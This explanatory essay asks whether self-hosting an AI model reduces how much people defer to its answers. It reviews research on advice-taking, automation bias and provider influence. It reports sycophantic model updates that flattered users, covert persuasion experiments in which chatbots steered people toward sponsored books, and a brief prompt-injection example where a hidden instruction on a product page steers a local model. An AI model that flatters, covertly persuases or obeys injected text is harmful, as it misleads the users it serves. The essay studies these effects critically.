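# Does owning and controlling an AI system reduce epistemic deference to it?

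## What does it mean to own an AI system, and what does it mean to defer to it?

Most people who use an AI chatbot reach it over the internet, through a hosted service. The model, a very large file of numbers used to turn a question into an answer, sits on a company's servers, and the company can change it at any time. Some people instead download a model and run it on their own computer, which makes it a self-hosted or local model. Those who do this, or urge others to, often give independence as a reason, because a model under one's own control should leave one's judgment freer. But independence can mean freedom from the company's influence or not believing the model too readily, and a person could have the first without the second.

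Suppose Ruth guesses that cooked rice keeps for four days in the fridge. She asks a hosted chatbot and gets the answer "ten days", which is far too long. Later she asks a model on her laptop and gets the same answer. Is she less likely to believe the answer when it comes from the laptop model?

Someone who runs a model on her own laptop might believe it less because she installed it herself, knows that it is a file on a disk, and may have watched it fail. She might also believe it more, because she chose it and set it up, and gets its answers without going through a company that has something to sell. To find out which is true, we need to know what owning the model involves and what would count as believing it less.

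### Four senses of owning

In the plainest sense, owning an AI system means running the model on your own hardware, as Ruth does. Her questions need not leave the house, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as an advantage for sensitive data. By default, the developer does not see her questions or the model's answers, as *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) notes.

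Possession is the right to keep the model and copy it. This depends on the model being open-weight, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware can download its weights (the numbers set by training) and run them. Once the weights are out, the developer can do little to withdraw access. But an open-weight model need not carry an open source licence, which, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gives anyone the legal freedom to use, study, modify and share a model for any purpose. Ruth may therefore hold a file that nobody can realistically take from her and still lack permission for some of the things she could do with it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best proprietary ones, so she gives up relatively little quality by using one.

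Control is the ability to change how the model behaves. Ruth can exercise shallow control by editing its instructions, the text the model receives before every conversation. She can exercise deeper control by fine-tuning it, which means changing its weights by training it further on examples she has picked. Many hosted services also let users write instructions, so shallow control does not require a model at home.

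Psychological ownership is the feeling that something is "mine", with or without legal title. *Exploring human-SAV interaction using LLMs* (2025) examined this feeling in a shared self-driving vehicle with a language model as its interface. In open-ended answers, 22 participants said familiarity, intimacy or privacy made the vehicle feel more like theirs, 21 said personalisation did, and 10 said a feeling of control did. Thirteen compared it to a taxi, which made it feel less like theirs. But when the survey asked about ownership directly, participants reported no strong feeling of it.

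Common arrangements combine these four senses in different ways.

| Arrangement | Runs on the user's hardware? | Can the user keep and copy it? | Can the user change it? | Does it feel like the user's own? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted chatbot | No | No | Barely | Perhaps, after long use |
| Customised hosted chatbot | No | No | Instructions only | More likely |
| Employer's or university's chatbot | No, though it may run on the institution's | No | Usually only the institution's staff can | Unclear |
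| Downloaded open-weight model | Yes | Yes, within the licence | Instructions and weights | Varies |
| Model the user has fine-tuned | Usually | Usually | Yes, and the user has done so | Likely |

The last row includes "usually" because some providers sell fine-tuning of models that stay on the providers' own servers. The university may own and control its chatbot in every practical sense, but to a student it is still somebody else's system, so a finding about "in-house" AI may not apply to a person who runs a model at home.

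The entries on feeling are the least certain. They get some support from *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (Wei, Subbiah and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed people about recent work they had done with AI. Several respondents felt they had adapted a model to themselves so thoroughly that it was now "their AI". Wei and colleagues wonder whether such set-ups are as distinctive as their makers believe. If the feeling of ownership comes from the effort of adapting a model, a hosted chatbot that someone has tinkered with for a year could well feel more owned than a model downloaded yesterday.

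### The system and the work

That survey mostly asked whether the finished work felt like the person's own. Its 64 respondents, largely heavy AI users recruited through the researchers' own networks, each described at least one task. They tended to disown work when they had merely approved what the AI produced ("I was in the loop, but I wasn't in charge") and to claim it when they had led the work or had revised or rejected the AI's output. Two respondents who could not draw felt strongly that their illustrated books were theirs, although AI had made the pictures. None of this depends on who owns the model. Ruth could disown a letter drafted by a model on her own laptop and take pride in one she had worked hard to get from a hosted service.

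People's feelings about an AI tool and their feelings about what they produce with it do affect each other somewhat. In an experiment reported in *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), two forms of AI writing help lowered people's felt ownership of their text by 1.03 and 0.85 points. Personalising the assistant raised it by 0.43, recovering roughly half of the loss. Felt ownership can also affect behaviour. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found that people felt less ownership of goals an AI had written for them, and that this accounted for 32% of the effect of AI authorship on whether they later acted. But that study concerned ownership of a goal, and neither study measured whether owning a *system* makes people more likely to accept a false answer from it.

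### Deference, reliance and trust

Epistemic deference means believing something because a source says so, with little or no weight given to one's own reasons. Ruth defers if she comes to think that rice keeps for ten days because that was the model's answer, and her grounds for thinking four drop out. (Philosophers disagree about when this is justified, and about whether a reliable machine's output should replace one's own reasons or join them, a choice that Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, works through.)

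Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever one believes or feels about it. If Ruth eats the rice on day nine because the system said it would keep for ten days, but half suspects that it has gone off, she relies on the answer without really deferring to it. If she believes the answer but throws the rice out because she is tired of eating it, she defers without relying.

In most experiments, researchers observe reliance and infer deference from it, which is reasonable but not conclusive. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) describes three conditions for fully adopting a belief from an AI: the belief arises because of the AI's output, the person reasons or acts on it, and it continues to guide them afterwards. In the paper's example, a newcomer to Cambridge asks a model for a grocery store, goes to the expensive one it recommends, and is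 still shopping there months later. A single visit would show only reliance, so researchers can't distinguish reliance from full adoption in a half-hour experiment.

Trust is an attitude, the expectation that a system will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain. It is easy to measure with a questionnaire but is a poor guide to behaviour. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of how people use AI advice and concluded that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily reveal whether people rely on the advice when they should. Someone may distrust a system but have to use it anyway, or report high trust in a system because it agrees with them. So if people who run their own models describe themselves as sceptical of AI, that does not show whether they catch more errors than other people do.

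Overreliance is following a system's advice when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice when it is right. Both definitions assume that an outsider could check whether the advice is right. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) points out that this isn't possible for many of the personal questions people now bring to chatbots, such as whether to quit a job. Sensible use is harder to distinguish from overreliance in those cases.

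### How to measure it

For numerical questions psychologists use the weight of advice. A person makes a first estimate, sees the advice, and then makes a final estimate:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Ruth first estimates four days, sees an answer of ten, and settles on seven. Her weight of advice is (7 − 4) / (10 − 4) = 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at four and 1 if she had moved to ten. If she had found the answer so silly that she moved down to three, it would be slightly negative.

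*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reports that people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and that general practitioners in one study, who assessed cancer risk with an AI, moved 54% of the way on average. Neither figure is alarming in itself, because moving about halfway is generally rational when advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. This measure of advice-taking is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and researchers often clip values below 0% or above 100%, which can hide the most extreme reactions.

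A more serious limitation for studying undue deference is that the formula doesn't account for whether the advice is correct. Ruth's score would still be 0.5 if rice did keep for ten days. To measure undue deference, we need to know both how often a person follows correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice.

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports an experiment in which 359 people were given seven reasoning puzzles that invite a quick wrong answer. Of these participants, 238 could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to give the correct answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one, confidently explained, on others. People who opened the chat followed 92.7% of the correct answers and 79.8% of the wrong ones. These figures describe observed behaviour, and the chatbot used a hosted model that nobody in the experiment owned.

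The 79.8% probably overstates the chatbot's influence. The planted error was one people tend to make on these puzzles anyway, and people working without AI got only 45.8% of the puzzles right, so some of those who "followed" the wrong answer would have given it without the chatbot. Accuracy is a more reliable measure. It fell to 31.5% on puzzles where the chatbot was set to be wrong and rose to 71.0% where it was set to be right. Most of the studies in Raees and Papangelis's review asked for an answer before showing the advice, which better separates agreement from influence.

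A single number can't fully describe how a user defers to a model, as two invented users show. Tom follows 90% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice, which is close to what people did in the puzzle experiment. Joan follows 70% and 20%. Suppose each has 100 yes-or-no questions and a model that is right on 80. Tom accepts 72 correct answers and 16 wrong ones, while Joan accepts 56 correct answers and 4 wrong ones. Joan defers less than Tom and is also far better at telling good answers from bad, since the gap between her two rates is 50 percentage points and the gap between his is 10.

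Suppose Tom becomes more suspicious of every answer, so that his rates of following correct and wrong answers both drop by 30 points, to 60% and 50%. He now follows 58 answers, slightly fewer than Joan's 60, but he is no more selective, because the gap between his rates is still 10 points. He avoids 6 errors but also rejects 24 correct answers he would have followed before. Ownership would have this effect if it made people warier of all their model's answers, and someone who counted only how often owners follow their model would call it a success.

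Selectivity does not guarantee a better score, either. On yes-or-no questions, rejecting the model's answer means giving the opposite one, so the original Tom is right 76 times and Joan 72. With a model this accurate, Joan loses more by rejecting correct answers than she gains by rejecting wrong ones. If the model's accuracy were below 75%, she would score higher than Tom.

### The causal question

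We can now state the question about Ruth as an experiment. Researchers would randomly assign people to two groups and give both the same model and the same answers, including some wrong ones. The only difference would be that one group owns the model. The experiment would test whether the owners follow fewer of the wrong answers while still following the right ones.

Comparing people who already run their own models with people who use ChatGPT would not show whether ownership reduces deference. People who run their own models chose to do so and probably know more about computers. Their models may also be smaller and make more mistakes, which would be a good reason to defer to them less.

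Each sense of ownership also needs its own experiment. Experimenters can vary location and possession fairly easily by running the same model on a laptop for some people and on a server for others, letting some of them keep it, and truthfully telling each person where it runs and whether they can keep it. Control is harder to vary because a user who changes the instructions also changes the answers, so experimenters would have to find a way to offer real controls while keeping the test answers fixed. They can't randomly assign a feeling of ownership, but they can assign experiences that tend to produce it, such as an afternoon spent setting up the model. Raees and Papangelis list people's ability to change or contest AI assistance among the under-explored topics in reliance research.

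*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) reports an experiment on advice labelled "personal AI", but the label meant an outside assistant, which no participant owned. Sixty-nine participants made forecasts for an imaginary city and received prepared advice, to which they gave an average weight of 0.38 when it was labelled "enterprise AI", 0.41 when it was labelled "personal AI" and 0.44 when it was labelled "human expert". Everyone saw the labels in the same order and on different tasks, so the order or the tasks could explain these differences. The differences are also weak evidence because the ranking depends on how the weights are calculated. A second method, which counts rounds with large disagreements more heavily, gave 0.65 for enterprise AI and 0.55 for the other two.

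Ownership might also change how often people consult an AI. Shaw and Nave's participants opened the chat on only slightly more than half of the puzzles. Suppose Ruth consults a hosted service on half of her questions and follows 80% of its errors. She then adopts 40% of all the errors it could have given her. If she instead consults an always-open model on her laptop for 90% of her questions but follows only 60% of its errors, she adopts 54%. She would end up with more false beliefs despite being more sceptical of each answer, so a fair test also has to count the questions on which people didn't consult the AI.

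## What outside influence does running a model yourself remove?

People who recommend local models usually worry about answers that benefit somebody, unlike a chatbot's claim to Ruth that cooked rice keeps for ten days. The company behind a hosted assistant can change what it tells hundreds of millions of people, and most of them would have no way of knowing.

Radsch (2026), in *The Battle for Cognitive Liberty in the Age of Corporate AI*, treats this as a threat to cognitive liberty, the freedom to form and hold beliefs without manipulation and to keep them private. Lawyers have to act in their clients' interest, but Radsch points out that no such duty applies to chatbots, while advertising gives the companies that run them a reason to act against their users' interests. She wants the law to impose a duty of loyalty on assistants, limit data collection, and separate the firms that make models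 from the firms that distribute them. She does not propose that people run their own models.

Others do see local control as part of the answer. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Grok Becomes ‘MechaHitler,’ Twitter Becomes X*, argues that when other people control the dials on a system, "they can, and almost always will, tweak those to their advantage". In a passage reprinted in *Security quotes of the week* (2025), he contrasts building your own set-up with "renting someone else's vision of how you should think and work". Buckenham, in *keep your models close*, calls remote models "the enclosure of the mind" and likes that a program in the Applications folder can't go bust or change its business model.

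The argument is that providers can steer their users and have reasons to, that steering changes what users believe, and that someone who runs the model herself has no provider to steer her. Companies' own statements show that they can steer users. How much steering changes beliefs depends heavily on what people ask about, and running a model yourself removes only some kinds of influence.

### Hidden instructions

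The quickest way to steer a hosted assistant is to edit its standing instructions, known as the system prompt, which users normally don't see.

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok replied to questions about subjects such as enterprise software with comments about "white genocide" in South Africa. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that early on 14 May someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic, and that the change had bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. According to The Decoder (2025), it had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

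In July Grok produced antisemitic conspiracy theories and called itself "MechaHitler". Because xAI by then published its prompts, outsiders could see that it had recently added two lines, one telling Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and the other telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the second line within days, as Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) also reported. Masnick says only that the two lines likely contributed, and the published prompts can't show whether xAI had changed anything else.

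Running the model yourself removes the provider's control over the system prompt. Ruth writes her own, and she can read and replace any default that comes with her software. People can get some of the same protection without owning a model. Masnick mentions that the search company DuckDuckGo lets users control their own system prompts, and the technologist Anil Dash (2026) wants everyone to use AI through open tools and interfaces. Both would take some control away from the provider, although the model would still run on the provider's servers.

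Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran the most realistic test so far of how much this protection matters, in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants got a version with a secret instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The rest kept the ordinary version, and at the end some of them also had one conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to change their mind on the same subject.

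| | Eight weeks of hidden arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift in a hypothetical yes-or-no vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The hidden arguments hardly changed anyone's mind, and the one-point shift in the vote was too small to distinguish from zero. One reason is that the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, so four in ten participants in the hidden-argument group never encountered the subject. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because participants whose usual conversations offered the most openings got more than twice as many of these arguments as those with the fewest, and their views shifted no more. A passing remark is probably a weak form of persuasion. The sentences about basic income came to a median of 54 words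 in a hidden conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

Participants who got the hidden arguments rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, but they reported trusting it as much as the others did.

A smaller test within the same project had a different result. During the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For some participants, the chatbot had been instructed to present social media favourably. Those participants' views shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden instruction seems to matter more when the user is already asking about its subject.

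These experiments measured the stated opinions of people using a hosted chatbot, none of whom ran their own model. The results give a rough idea of how much influence Ruth would escape by leaving a provider that behaved this way. She would escape little on political questions that she rarely raises.

### Updates to the model

A provider can also replace the model itself. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that the company began rolling out on 24 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. It also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

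OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company launched the update anyway. It didn't announce the update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

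By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It edited the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first post about the episode, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

This case extends the argument for local control because nobody at OpenAI had set out to persuade anyone. Masnick worries about owners who adjust their models to suit themselves. OpenAI adjusted its model partly in response to what users had said they liked, and users still ended up with a model that gave worse advice, without being told.

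Self-hosting removes this channel too. The file on Ruth's laptop stays the same until she replaces it, so anything she has learned about where it tends to go wrong stays useful. But nobody repairs the file either. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic version within days, but if that version had been a download, some people would probably still be running it.

### Advertising

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. The test covered logged-in adults on the free tier and the low-cost Go plan, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI matches each advertisement to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and responses to advertising. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that the advertising business reached $1 billion in annualised revenue in under 200 days. By 21 October it covered 89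 countries and had attracted over 100,000 advertisers, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

OpenAI says that it labels advertisements in ChatGPT, keeps them visually separate from the answers, and does not let them influence those answers. If so, they resemble advertisements beside a newspaper article. The more serious worry is that an assistant might recommend a product because somebody paid for the recommendation.

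Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested how well that would work in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 frequent e-book readers to choose a book to keep from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored book 20% of the time.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
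|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% |

Putting sponsored books first made little difference. Telling the chatbot to promote them added 34 percentage points, and labels reduced this effect so slightly that the reduction could have been due to chance. When the chatbot was told to hide what it was doing, it persuaded fewer people, but only 14.6% of participants reported noticing any bias.

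Unlike the basic-income study, this one recorded what people chose. But the stakes were low, and most people in every group took a dollar when offered it in place of the book they had just picked, so their preferences were not strong. A chatbot might have less influence over a larger purchase, such as a car.

Even so, the effect is far larger than any effect of hidden arguments in the basic-income study, most likely because shoppers ask for recommendations. Every conversation is a chance for the chatbot to influence them, and they often have no firm view to overcome. How much Ruth gains by leaving a provider therefore depends on what she uses an assistant for. If she mostly asks it what to buy, and the provider sells its recommendations, she could gain a lot.

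Self-hosting removes advertising by the provider, but OpenAI's users can also avoid it without self-hosting. OpenAI currently shows no advertisements on its more expensive plans, and free users can opt out in exchange for fewer messages a day.

### Tailoring to personal data

A hosted assistant can draw on a record of what a user has told it. In Techdirt's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*, Alex Komoroske argues that people should own this record outright, so that nobody else can see or analyse it without permission.

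The evidence on how much tailoring adds to persuasion is mixed. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) cites some research in which messages fitted to people's psychological traits were more persuasive, and other research in which targeting gave mixed gains over generic messages that were already persuasive. In the paper's own experiment, 1,035 people asked a chatbot for everyday advice. Some gave it a personal profile first, and some used a chatbot whose instructions contained a hidden aim. When existing automated methods for detecting manipulation were run on the conversations, the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved, so a user who screens an assistant's answers for manipulative wording may learn little about how much it is influencing her.

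Running the model yourself reduces this influence because no company holds Ruth's profile or decides how to use it. But if her software saves old conversations and feeds them back to the model, the answers will still be tailored to her, and they could lean towards her opinions even if no company intended it. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of users had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

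Whether the record stays with her depends on the software around the model. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) tested this in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*. They planted unique codes in prompts, ran the prompts through popular programs for local models, and then searched for the codes.

Some of their findings should reassure Ruth. They monitored 205 sessions of Ollama, one of these programs, and saw no attempt to contact an outside server. A similar test of LM Studio, another of the programs, found no prompts leaving the machine. So in these tests, running a model locally did remove the provider.

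But the version of LM Studio they tested saved prompts in a readable log by default, and the researchers could still recover them days later. Changing one setting stopped this. They also found a flaw in llama.cpp, the software that runs the model in many local set-ups. When two people shared a server with an optional conversation-saving feature switched on, one could load the other's saved conversation. This worked in all 200 attempts. The flaw would matter to Ruth if she ran a model for her family or a small office.

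Ibrahim and colleagues also used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, to look for exposed servers. On 4 July 2026 it listed 32,723 Ollama endpoints (addresses where the software accepts requests) that anyone on the internet could reach. Some owners may have intended this, and some of the servers may belong to companies or researchers, so the count doesn't measure how many people wrongly believe that their model is private. It also leaves out everyone whose server is properly closed, so it doesn't show what share of Ollama users are exposed.

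The study does show that people can run the software themselves and still leave it open to strangers. Ruth can close her server and turn off the log, but until she learns that these settings exist, the people who chose the defaults have decided for her. The study tested software and did not measure anyone's beliefs, so it is evidence about how much control owners have but doesn't show how readily they defer.

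### What comes with the download

A model's weights carry the results of its maker's training choices, so anyone who downloads the weights gets those results too. Radsch writes that the Chinese company DeepSeek manipulates its model's output to match Communist Party policy, as Chinese law requires. DeepSeek releases open-weight models, so any slant that comes from training is also in the copy Ruth runs on her laptop, even though no company sits between her and the model. She wouldn't find it by reading the system prompt.

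A model can also change people's views without being instructed to. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), people discussed policy questions for about ten minutes with one of six models, which ran with almost no system prompt. Their views shifted by similar amounts whichever model they talked to. The shifts tended to go in the same direction as those in deliberative polls, where citizens discuss a policy with balanced information, so some participants may have changed their views because they learned something.

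Two of the five models in the shopping experiment, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3, are open-weight. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between the five in how well they steered people towards sponsored books. Anyone who downloads such a model therefore gets its ability to persuade, but Ruth's copy has no operator telling it what to sell.

Velez and colleagues gave their chatbot its slant through the system prompt alone and measured a tiny effect. They note that further training can make models more persuasive, so a slant trained into the weights could have a larger effect. Nobody has tested such a slant in an eight-week field experiment.

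Self-hosting doesn't remove the maker's influence on the model, but it lets Ruth switch to a model from another maker or fine-tune the one she has. She would have to suspect a slant before doing either, and fine-tuning on examples she picked herself may just replace the maker's slant with her own. Buckenham, who prefers local models, concedes that their users are "still beholden to the manoeuvrings of the giants", because someone has to spend a lot of money training a model and then decide to give it away.

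### What comes back in through the web

A model on a laptop has no information about events after its training unless someone supplies it, so many owners connect the model to web search. Other people can then influence its answers again. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* predicts that people will increasingly write online to get AI systems to notice their work and include it in responses. A page written for that purpose can reach a local model as easily as a hosted one. Velez and colleagues think that steering a chatbot through biased sources could have larger effects than the ones they found.

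Web pages can also bring hidden instructions back. Ibrahim and colleagues mention earlier research on prompt injection, in which a model follows commands contained in text it reads during a task. Suppose Ruth has removed the provider's system prompt and asks her model to compare kettles. If a shop's product description contains a hidden instruction to favour the shop's own kettle, the model may follow it. Plug-ins raise the same problem because each one lets an outside service give the model text to read. Some also send that service part of the user's request.

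Ruth can limit this by choosing her sources, which is one of the freedoms Masnick wants users to have. She can also leave web search off, but then the answers grow steadily more out of date. With search on, self-hosting changes who selects the outside material but does not keep it out.

### Free of the provider and still deferring

Suppose Ruth writes her own system prompt, keeps the same model file, closes her server to the internet and leaves web search off. No company can now change the answers she gets. When she asks how long cooked rice keeps, the model still answers "ten days" because the mistake is in the weights, and her precautions don't make her any more likely to check.

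Removing the provider could take away a reason to doubt a model, although some people think that running one teaches its owner to doubt it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), telling people that a model was biased against their party made it less able to talk them out of misconceptions. The warning had a strong effect in four topic areas and almost none in two others. Someone who suspects a company of having an agenda might discount its chatbot's answers in a similar way, then become less wary once the company is no longer involved.

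Suspicion of a source does not always reduce its influence. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) reports that people moved towards an AI's position at much the same rate whichever country they believed the model came from. Nobody in either experiment owned the model, so we can't tell whether ownership would make people more trusting. Either way, people who run a model without relying on any provider can still believe whatever it says.

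## How strongly do people defer to automated advice, whoever runs the system?

Without the provider, Ruth still has a model that is sometimes wrong and whatever tendency she already had to believe it. To judge whether owning the model weakens that tendency, we need to know how strong it is in people who don't own the system they use. Psychologists have measured it since the 1990s, with cockpit aids, rule-based advisers and, most recently, chatbots. None of their participants owned the system, so the results give us a baseline to compare owners with, but no evidence about owners themselves.

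### Wrong prompts and missing prompts

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt. Ruth makes one if she eats nine-day-old rice because of the model's answer, even though a food-safety leaflet on her fridge advises against it. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid didn't flag it. Ruth makes one if she asks the model what to throw out before a holiday and overlooks the rice because it isn't on the model's list.

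*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment she published in 1999 with Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching a set of gauges and a map. They had to press the correct button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times in a little over an hour.

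Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told them that the aid could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and on another six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or the map.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, or about 41%, compared with 0.18 for students without it. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong recommendations, or about 65%. Only one student followed none of them, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

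The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 events, compared with 83.68 for the others. Its correct prompts led them to get about 11 more events right, and its failures led them to get about six more wrong. But the aid itself was right on 88 events, so students who could have checked it against perfect instruments did hardly better than if they had obeyed it every time. *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (1989) argues that people can easily do worse with a fallible aid than without one, even when the aid alone would beat them, if they accept its mistakes and override its good advice.

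The students underrated the aid. On average they guessed that it had announced 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They still followed most of its wrong recommendations. Someone who runs her own model and says she knows it makes mistakes could easily do the same. However, students who thought the aid had given more wrong prompts tended to make fewer errors of both kinds.

A second experiment in the same report, with 144 students, suggests that knowing about these errors can prevent only some of them. Students whose training explained the two kinds of error made an average of 2.59 commission errors out of six, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training, but just as many omission errors. Working with a partner reduced neither kind.

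### Attention

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the research on both errors and traced much of the problem to attention. When a person has several jobs to do at once and an aid handles one of them, the jobs she still does by hand take up her attention, and she checks the automated one less often than she should. This does no harm until the aid fails. They found the pattern in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

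Sutton, Arnold and Holt (2022), in *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance*, argue that people defer even more to an aid that has worked well for a long time, because they have less reason to check its advice.

Skitka's results fit this account only partly. If the aid had freed her students' attention, they should have steered better or found the work easier, but they did neither, so something other than a sensible division of labour may have been involved. Students who agreed that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors, and their agreement correlated strongly with commission errors (0.66). But they answered that question after the flights, so some of them may have been describing what they had noticed themselves doing.

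Unlike them, Ruth has nothing to steer and can read the answer to her question at leisure. If divided attention were the whole explanation, she would have little to worry about.

### Advice that people have time to read

Expert systems, which many firms adopted in the 1980s and 1990s, gave advice of this kind. Their designers tried to write down a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules, which the software applied to the facts of a case. Users could normally consider the advice before deciding.

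In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave 71 people cases in which an expert system's advice was wrong. Thirty-six agreed with it every time. Compared with the 35 who disagreed at least once, they reported less mental effort, did worse on questions about what they had read, and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had just trusted the system.

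He explained this with the elaboration likelihood model, a theory that people are persuaded either by weighing an argument or by relying on a shortcut, such as the standing of whoever makes it. His recall test makes the study unusually informative about deference, because people who remember little of an argument probably didn't accept it on its merits. But participants sorted themselves into the two groups, so people with little interest in the cases might both agree more and remember less, in which case the system's influence would be smaller than it looks.

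One shortcut people use is to assume that computers are impartial. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998), 84 people judged expert systems more objective and rational than human advisers who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as if–then rules.

Two decades later, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found a similar preference for algorithmic advice over human advice, on subjective questions as well as objective ones. Experienced professionals were the exception and relied on the algorithm less. When Logg and colleagues asked academic researchers to predict the result, more than 85% expected people to prefer human advice.

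People don't always prefer automated advice. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment in which people imagining themselves as patients were more willing to accept an operation when a doctor recommended it than when a computer did. They also cite several experiments in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, although in Dijkstra's work people still preferred the expert system after it made errors.

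These studies varied whether advice came from a machine or a person, but not who ran the machine. A model on a laptop is still a machine, and if Ruth expects computers to be objective, she might expect it even more of one that no company can tamper with.

### Experts, novices and their employers

In the 1980s the large accounting firms promoted expert systems as a way to cut labour costs and share scarce expertise, but a decade later they had largely given up on them. In 1998 Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton proposed the theory of technology dominance to explain why. The theory predicts who will rely on such a system and how it will affect their decisions and skills. Sutton and colleagues later restated and extended it.

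According to the theory, people with little experience rely on a system most, and rely on it less as they learn the work. Experienced people turn to it when a task is hard, and then rely on it more if they know the system well and if it seems to approach the problem as an expert would.

The effect on decisions depends on how well the user and the system match. A novice using an expert-level system risks making poor decisions because she may give it poor information and can't tell whether its advice is reasonable. An expert who treats the system as a colleague, sometimes leading and sometimes following, should make better decisions. The theory predicts that years of steady use reduce people's skill and eventually slow the growth of knowledge in their profession.

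Sutton and colleagues describe much supporting evidence. In one study, an expert system made novice insolvency professionals more biased and experienced ones less biased. Physicians using a diagnostic system dropped their own diagnosis when it wasn't among the options on the screen, and in 5.2% of all cases they dropped a correct diagnosis. More experienced physicians were less affected.

Relying on automated systems can also erode people's skills. One company withdrew a tax-planning system after a few years and found that the staff who used to do the work could no longer do it alone. Rinta-Kahila (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, uses an accounting case study to explain how this happens. As people rely more on the system, they grow complacent, keep less track of the work and assess the output less carefully. Their skills then erode, and they and their managers may not realise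 it. Junior auditors at one firm that Sutton and colleagues discuss even felt they were better than their predecessors, because the software made the tasks so easy.

The only owners in this research are employers. Accounting firms had audit systems built to their own specifications and told staff to use them, and airlines and hospitals often have similar control over their equipment. The people who deferred were auditors, physicians and pilots, who mostly used what their employer provided. So an employer's control over a system does not stop its staff from deferring to it, but we can't infer from this what happens when the person who controls the system also reads its advice.

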